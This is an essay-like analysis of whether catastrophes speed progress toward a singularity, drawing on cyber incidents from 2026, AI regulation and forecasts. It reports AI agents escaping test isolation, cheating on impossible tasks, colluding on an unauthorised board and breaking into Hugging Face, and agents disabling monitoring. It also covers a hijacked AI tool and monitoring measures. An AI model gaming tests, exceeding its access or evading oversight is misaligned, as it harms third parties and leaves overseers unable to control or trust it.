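AI can find and repair the software flaws that attackers exploit, so a disastrous cyberattack could lead governments and companies to pay for better AI defences. The extra work would go into AI, the technology most likely to lead to a singularity. Droughts and oil shortages, by contrast, mostly push inventors toward crops, batteries and solar panels, which do little to bring a singularity closer.

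But they might restrict AI instead, especially if an AI system carried out the attack. The events of 2026 offer some evidence on which response is stronger, although none did damage on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected, until they could do little else. By a common estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those online. Some universities and laboratories disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the people distributing a fix.

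Within weeks, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), so that experts could share warnings and fixes. A court convicted Morris in 1990 and gave him probation, community service and a fine. The internet kept growing rapidly.

CERT improved the response to attacks but didn't make software much safer. One of the flaws the worm had exploited was a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has room for and overwrites adjacent memory. In July 2001 the Code Red worm used another buffer overflow to infect about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Programmers knew how to prevent such flaws, but checking every line of a large program cost more than most companies would pay.

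### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack without any human telling them to.

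The apparent motive was to pass a test. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight by the test's designers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found the answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

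METR's team had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the evidence, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. But the two accounts agree on the main events. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded it. Something similar happened with Ofria's digital organisms, where selection favoured whatever passed the test.

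The agents obtained some private data and passwords, but they did not affect OpenAI's customers. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the investigation used $4–15 million worth of computing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which seems about right, since it was alarming but did little damage.

Land argues that accelerating events leave institutions too little time to respond. The break-in supports him only in part, because OpenAI had time to prevent it and most of the means. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before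 the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. It stopped the tests, locked away the main model and suspended much of the research in which models could run code.

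On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Astra had taken no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so OpenAI might have slowed down even without the break-in.

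The break-in probably did make a difference, though. The industry wasn't obviously growing more cautious beforehand, since in February Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful to control. A source told Axios in August that the incident had begun a broader change in how the leading companies thought about building larger models safely. That change may not explain every later delay, since Anthropic said no incident had prompted it to postpone training its next model in November.

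OpenAI's slowdown was short. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after it disclosed the break-in, though only a limited group of organisations had access at first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips in the company's largest training run so far.

The extra monitoring is a more lasting cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Suppose that it covered everything the company does, and that the company's effective computing power would otherwise grow sixfold a year, as in the example of a war over Taiwan. The monitoring would then put OpenAI

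ln(1.2)/ln(6) ≈ 0.10 years,

or about five weeks, behind its old path. With the two-week pause, the total delay would be about seven weeks.

Some of the safety work could make up for this delay. Agents that spend days on a pointless attack waste computing power, and customers will hand over more work to agents they trust. OpenAI built a new test from the incident to see whether a model would overstep its limits when a task was difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never did. That could be a real improvement, but one test is weak evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

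Both companies turned to AI for protection. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. An accelerationist would predict this demand for AI. So far, though, much of the demand has been for monitoring existing models, which takes computing that researchers could have used to develop better ones.

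### Lawsuits and bills

Congress and the states were already paying attention to AI before July, so the break-in did not cause everything that came after it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did it follow from the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Late June | A House bill would make AI developers report safety incidents | No, it came first |
| Late July | The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut a model down at once | Yes, at least in its timing |
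| 23 July | The FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, audits and incident reports | No, work on it had begun earlier |
| August | A congressman seeks to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| October | Several states sue OpenAI over harm to chatbot users | No |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the break-in | Yes |
| 19 November | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act | Partly |

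The text of the FRONTIER Act released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) bears a time stamp from the morning after OpenAI's disclosure. But according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), one of its sponsors, the bill was part of a broader legislative framework. The break-in gave the bill's supporters a new argument. Trahan told Nextgov (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026) that the break-in was a preview of catastrophic risk. It fell far short of the bill's threshold for such a risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

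Another bill would have the government track how far AI systems can carry out AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office describes it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow automated AI development.

None of this has led to a law that slows AI yet. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. By early December, Congress still hadn't passed any of the main bills on frontier AI, the most advanced models.

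But the proposals have become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act would have set a uniform national standard. The break-in probably contributed to this change, and presumably the employees' statement, the arrival of more powerful models and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections did too. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs 2026), one sponsor cites both recent incidents and warnings from experts.

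The SAFE AI Act could affect the date of a singularity most directly. It would let a federal agency order companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research, the feedback loop that Good expected to produce an intelligence explosion. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. At sixfold growth a year, effective computing power would multiply by almost 15 in that time. Land's point about slow decisions applies better to this delay than to the break-in, although the act would also provide emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

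California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a clearer consequence. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating the company after the attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. That may be a poor defence in court, but an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to carry on.

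A general rule on liability could do more. Alexander's fish farmers would all run their filters, even without an agreement, if each had to pay for the damage he did to the other farms. The SAFE AI Act would similarly make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people and companies. Companies would still compete, but they would no longer gain by leaving others to pay for their accidents.

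### The November outages and the Binance theft

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack. The Associated Press reported that officials and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

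AI played an indirect part. It had found so many software flaws that organisations were rushing to install patches, and a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. This danger is older than the recent surge in patching. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

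The outages are a warning about the mechanism of need. AI can find a flaw in minutes, but a hospital or an airline still has to check that the repair won't stop its other programs from working. If checking takes as long as before, finding flaws faster mostly produces a longer queue of unchecked repairs. The outages give companies a reason to pay for automated testing, which could shorten the queue, but also a reason to install changes more slowly.

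In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, and American authorities had recovered $1.2 billion by mid-November. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, during which they held fake job interviews and took control of an AI tool belonging to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the takeover of the tool was the only new element, and that the thieves could have carried out the other steps without AI.

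If Segal is right, the theft is a reason to give AI tools less access to money and passwords. Limiting their access would slow adoption in the businesses that most want to automate, at least until developers make the tools harder to hijack. If a bank waits a year to install an AI agent, developers can still train better models, but they have less income to pay for the training.

### Proofs that software is safe

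The best evidence of progress in defence comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Testing tries a limited number of inputs and can miss the one an attacker finds, whereas a proof covers every input within its assumptions. A simple, trusted program can check each step of the proof.

Proving that code does exactly what its specification requires has taken too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, the kernel, or innermost part, of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had completed such a proof for about 8,700 lines of its code. It took about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on general tools and methods.

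On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Other programs reuse the code in these libraries, so one flaw can expose thousands of products. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while the new proofs cover narrower properties, for example that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Multiplying 20 person-years by 123 would therefore overstate the saving. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, unlike much real software. Still, memory errors include the buffer overflows behind the Morris and Code Red worms, and in 2019 Microsoft attributed about 70% of the security flaws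 it fixed each year to memory errors.

A fall in the cost of verification explains the result better than the Hugging Face break-in does, though the break-in came three months before the announcement, early enough for the project to have been a response to it. Suppose that verifying a library takes 20 person-years at $200,000 each, or $4 million, and that flaws in the library would otherwise cost its users $100,000. If a crisis tripled the expected damage, verification would still be far too expensive. If AI cut the cost by 99%, to $40,000, verification would be worthwhile without any crisis.

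The technology was also improving before the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, without a security crisis to prompt the work. In August 2025 DARPA finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA had founded CERT in response to the Morris worm, but it funded this contest to improve defences before a disaster.

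Crisis may still have influenced where people applied the proofs once they became easier to produce, which would be another case of directed innovation. The extent of that influence is hard to estimate because the same advance in AI makes both attack and defence easier. A year with many AI-driven attacks will therefore tend to be a year of rapid progress in defence, even if the attacks do not cause it.

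### If an attack did far more damage

These cases can't show how people would react to an attack that cut off electricity to a large region for months. That would probably depend on whom they blamed. If a hostile state had launched the attack, governments would have the same reason to spend as in wartime, and much of the money could go to AI. If an AI system had escaped its developers' control, the demand for restrictions would be much stronger than it was in 2026.

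The nuclear industry offers a partial precedent for the second case. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, but regulators then tightened their rules, which delayed reactors under construction and made them more expensive. But the accident gets too much of the blame for the industry's decline, because orders for new American reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s.

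A long halt would be hard to make up for. Suppose the law stopped the training of leading models for one year, and demand for automated defence afterwards made AI progress 10% faster. AI would take ten years after the halt ended to catch up to where it would have been without it. If the restrictions lasted only two weeks, as OpenAI's pause did, catching up would take about five months.

A large enough attack would also damage the chip factories and power supply that AI depends on. In August 2018, a variant of the WannaCry worm got into TSMC's factories in Taiwan when staff installed a new machine without checking it for viruses. Production stopped at several sites, and the company needed about three days to recover, even though it still had electricity, spare parts and working suppliers. If an attack also hit the power grid and the suppliers, engineers would have to repair those as well as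 the factories before demand for better AI could lead to any more chips.

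## How these scenarios compare with other futures

A singularity could arrive without a catastrophe, or a catastrophe could leave the world permanently poorer. The plausibility of the accelerationist path depends partly on these other possible futures.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. People may die out (extinction), or build civilisations that keep falling and rising again (recurrent collapse). Technology may level off not far above where it is today (plateau). Or it may change human life so radically, for example by letting people live for centuries, that Bostrom calls the result posthumanity. Posthumanity could come abruptly, through a singularity, or gradually.

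The catastrophe-driven path combines two of these families. It begins with a decline, as in a collapse, and then reaches posthumanity sooner than the world otherwise would have. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could give them. If he is right and a singularity is possible, the world can reach one without a catastrophe.

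| Path | What starts it | What it assumes | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-driven leap | A war, plague, crash or political breakdown | The boost outweighs the damage and reaches AI | Technology overtakes its old path instead of just regaining its old level |
| Singularity through ordinary growth | Research and investment in normal times | AI improves itself faster than further improvements get harder | Doubling times keep shrinking without a shock |
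| Collapse and recovery | A disaster that wrecks civilisation but leaves survivors | Knowledge, crops and usable fuel survive | Farming, trade and schools restart within a generation |
| Permanent collapse or extinction | An engineered virus, nuclear war or uncontrolled AI | Dangerous technology spreads faster than defences | Near misses become more frequent and more serious |
| Long stagnation | Ideas run short, or a stable regime blocks change | Every route to superintelligence is blocked | AI progress slows although spending keeps rising |
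| Deliberate slowing or steering | Companies or governments agree on limits | Rivals can check on one another | AI progress slows under limits that outsiders can verify |

### A singularity through ordinary growth

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, tracks AI progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best public models were at about that level in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

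A constant doubling time would mean only exponential growth, but METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months in its original study, which covered models released between 2019 and early 2025. A shrinking doubling time is what one would expect on the way to a singularity, although METR has changed its tasks since that study, so its earlier and later estimates aren't strictly comparable.

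The tasks behind these figures are mostly in software and have answers that are easy to check. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness could hold back an intelligence explosion even if time horizons kept growing.

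There is also more direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's work in October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

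The assessment led several forecasters to revise their dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now thinks AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its members also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of automated AI research before 2029, so these forecasts could easily change again.

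Other commentators are more cautious or have different worries. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI alignment, thinks AI could take over within a year, according to Mowshowitz's round-up, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Mowshowitz also acknowledges many sceptics. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

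Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first stage has become much stronger. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and extra labour may achieve less and less unless the number of chips grows too. He therefore expects automated research sooner than he used to, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

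None of these forecasts depends on a catastrophe, and neither did the main advances behind today's AI. The deep-learning boom took off in 2012, when three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Wars and the Cold War helped pay for early computers and chips, as an accelerationist could point out, but that doesn't show that AI needs another emergency now.

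Catastrophe might still speed up progress that is already fast, but its benefits would have little time to make up for its damage. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a disaster next spring would have to produce its benefits in less than the eleven months that Covid-19 vaccines took, without disrupting the supply of chips or electricity.

### Would civilisation recover?

Most disasters that historians can study were local. When one society fell, others survived and preserved its knowledge. After a worldwide collapse, no outside society would be left to do this, but Bostrom still finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive and never recover from.

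The philosopher William MacAskill defends a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, about 80 million would remain, along with libraries, tools and crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years. He notes that Hiroshima regained its population in little more than a decade after the atomic bomb, but the example is weak because the rest of Japan could send food, workers and equipment. His main worry is fuel, since the Industrial Revolution relied on easily reached coal, much of which is gone. He counts this as a reason to leave some of the rest in the ground.

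Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, is more pessimistic in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that past collapses often freed people from exploitative rulers, and that people could go back to farming or foraging. But most people today couldn't feed themselves without distant suppliers, and a modern collapse could involve nuclear weapons. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) adds that a civilisation might recover its technology but end up with worse institutions or values than before.

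For a catastrophe to accelerate progress, civilization must not only recover but also advance further than it would have without the catastrophe. Suppose a collapse set technology back to the level of 1800, and survivors with good libraries rebuilt it twice as fast as people first developed it. They would reach today's level in about 2140. That delay of more than a century is small on Bostrom's timescale of thousands of years, but it would probably postpone a singularity.

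Civilisation could also collapse and recover repeatedly. Bostrom thinks such a cycle is unlikely to last, because whatever caused it would have to stop every civilisation from advancing without ever killing everyone. If each round had even a 5% chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, the chance of the cycle continuing after 50 rounds would be under 8%.

### Five scenarios for 2075

Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, tried to put numbers on collapse and recovery. They wrote five stories that run to 2075:

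- rapid growth that ends in collapse, after an accident with a new energy technology;
- a climate disaster, with a drought that destroys half the world's food production;
- runaway AI, helped by human elites;
- synthetic organisms that escape from laboratories;
- a world war that leads to a nuclear winter.

They then chose 19 indicators, such as GDP and trade, to represent technology, society, ecology, health, the economy and government. They extended each indicator's past trend to 2075 and adjusted its growth rate for the events in each story, usually halving it for a severe shock. They based the recovery on the Great Depression, assuming that the effects last about ten years and are worst in the first five to seven.

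In this model, the world recovers within 25 years from even a terrible single catastrophe, but when several strike close together around 2050, there is no visible recovery by 2075. This difference comes largely from the assumptions. Undheim and Ahmad modelled recovery from single shocks on the Depression, while for combined shocks they assumed negative growth and very little rebound. The exercise is a useful reminder that the spacing of disasters matters, but it is weak evidence about how many the world could survive.

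The recovery in these scenarios is also weaker than an accelerationist requires. If growth halves from 3% to 1.5% for ten years and then returns to 3%, the economy never shrinks, but it stays permanently about 14% below its old path. In the war scenario, wartime research increases, but free science declines and GDP barely returns to its 2025 level by 2075.

### When more people can cause a disaster

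Technology can also make catastrophe more likely, as Alexey Turchin, who studies the risk of extinction, has long argued. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, model what happens as dangerous tools become cheaper. Suppose n groups have a technology, and each has a probability p of causing a global catastrophe in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is

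1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

If 100 groups each have a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years. But the number of groups grows as prices fall. If it doubles every two years, the risk reaches 10% after about ten years and 95% after about twenty. Making every group ten times safer would delay these dates by only about seven years.

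These figures correct slips in the 2018 draft, which still contains its authors' queries about the equations, but the pattern is the same. Shovelain and Turchin conclude that the danger would be concentrated in a single "dangerous decade" that could begin in the 2020s, before any singularity.

The model's weak point is its assumption that p stays constant. If better defences halved p every two years, they would cancel the growth in the number of groups, and the total risk would again take about a century to reach 10%. Shovelain and Turchin give computer viruses as an example of a fast-growing threat, citing a thousandfold increase in the 1980s, but viruses didn't destroy computing, partly because defences improved too. Shovelain and Turchin also describe a version in which the technology itself becomes more dangerous, and the risk rises from negligible to near certain within about two years.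 There is no evidence to determine the numbers in that version.

The model also doesn't include a singularity, so it can't show whether catastrophe would come before one. If AI research becomes fully automatic within a year or two, the singularity could come first. The singularity could also be the catastrophe, since uncontrolled AI is one of the dangers Shovelain and Turchin have in mind.

Their most interesting suggestion is that technological risk might limit itself. Smaller catastrophes are probably more likely than larger ones, so a smaller one might stop technological progress before anyone could build something that would kill everybody. This is the opposite of the accelerationist view that disaster would speed technology up.

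### A long stagnation

Catastrophe would be most useful for reaching a singularity in a future where technology stagnates. If technology were stuck, as Land believes it is in the West, someone who wanted a singularity above all might think even a very destructive shock was worth the harm. The pace of AI makes it hard to argue that technology is stuck now, but progress could still slow down.

In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire expects technological progress to level off, because other accelerating trends have. World population growth sped up for thousands of years, then peaked in the 1960s at about 2.2% a year. Discoveries in fundamental physics came fastest in the early and middle twentieth century. LePoire thinks a slower pace might be welcome, since people would have more time to test new technologies and deal with their side effects.

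A slowdown is much easier to imagine than a permanent halt. Bostrom argues that if superintelligence requires a long series of feasible steps, difficulty only delays it. A permanent halt would need an obstacle that blocked AI, biotechnology and every other route. People could also give up the research voluntarily, but every country would have to stop and stick to that decision for thousands of years. Bostrom thinks a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might enforce this.

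Some researchers hope that people will choose something like a plateau before natural limits force them into one. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) discuss a hypothesis by Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett that civilisations which keep growing faster eventually exhaust themselves, unless they learn to put stability ahead of growth. To help with this, Zhang and colleagues propose a worldwide forecasting system that combines predictions from people and AI. They acknowledge that forecasts can change the behaviour they predict. Better forecasts also wouldn't give rivals a reason to trust each other.

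### Slowing and steering

Vitalik Buterin described d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to e/acc. The d stands for defence, and also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them. His examples include air filters and vaccines against pandemics, cryptography and more secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true online. In Turchin's model, the goal of d/acc is to lower p faster than n rises.

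However, many technologies serve both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever runs it first. Buterin also doubts that defence will be enough if superintelligence arrives soon. In a 2025 sequel, he suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years in an emergency. Large AI chips would run only with weekly approval from several international bodies. That might work, but it would concentrate a great deal of power, which is hard to reconcile with decentralisation.

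Anthropic has tried something much more modest. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. In remarks quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted it, so companies can evidently slow down, at least briefly, without a disaster.

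But the AI Futures Project calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate slightly understates the effect.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. This could have more effect, because the wait recurs with every generation. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates for waits that last throughout the period of rapid AI progress:

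| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so his own proposal would fall well short of that. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the driver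 should stop instead of slowing down a little.

By comparison, the Taiwan war scenario described earlier would set AI back by about two years if software progress fell to half its usual pace. On these rough figures, a catastrophe would slow AI more than any measure a leading company has adopted or Amodei has proposed. A deliberate slowdown of several years would probably require an agreement between the United States and China. Lifland wants companies to pause first, partly to show China they are serious. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

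### Progress for the survivors

William Gibson's novel *The Peripheral* (2014) describes a future that fits none of these paths neatly. Part of it takes place in twenty-second-century London, after a slow disaster that its people call the Jackpot. No single event caused it. Drought, failing crops, epidemics and the loss of useful antibiotics killed about 80% of humanity over some forty years. While people were dying, scientists found cheap clean energy, new medicines and machines that could build almost anything. The survivors live in great comfort in a nearly empty city that a few rich families control.

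*Towards Esoteric Futures beyond the Apocalypse* (Van Leeuwen, 2026) criticises the habit of imagining either climate collapse or a technological singularity as the one future that awaits everybody. In the Jackpot, Gibson imagines both happening at once, to different people, but he doesn't present the deaths as the cause of the inventions.

Whether this could happen depends largely on how many people it takes to sustain advanced technology. Today the death of 80% of humanity would almost certainly stop the production of advanced chips, much as Egypt's irrigation failed after the Black Death because there were too few workers. But if AI and robots learn to do most of the work, including repairs, a small population could keep technology advancing. Automation would make the Jackpot more plausible, and the people who own the machines would need everyone else less.

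Such a disaster could look like a success by standard measures. Suppose ten billion people have an average income of $15,000, then eight billion die and income per head triples to $45,000. Total factor productivity may well have risen too. But total income has fallen by 40%, from $150 trillion to $90 trillion, and even that figure leaves out most of the loss because it counts the deaths only as lost income. Wages rose after the Black Death, but the average likewise covers only the survivors.

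Bostrom prefers the term "technological development" to "progress" because greater technical power doesn't necessarily make anything better. He describes a recoverable collapse, from the viewpoint of humanity's long-term future, as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he adds that perhaps we should regard it as unimaginably bad. Land measures the future by its intelligence, so he would have little reason to regret the Jackpot, even though most people die in it.

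Kemp argues that many ordinary people became healthier after the western Roman Empire fell, even though building and trade declined. If he is right, a collapse that set technology back improved some people's lives. Gibson's Jackpot would do the reverse, advancing technology while making people's lives worse. Anyone who claims that catastrophe brings progress therefore has to specify whether they mean better machines or better lives, and whether they are counting the people who didn't survive.
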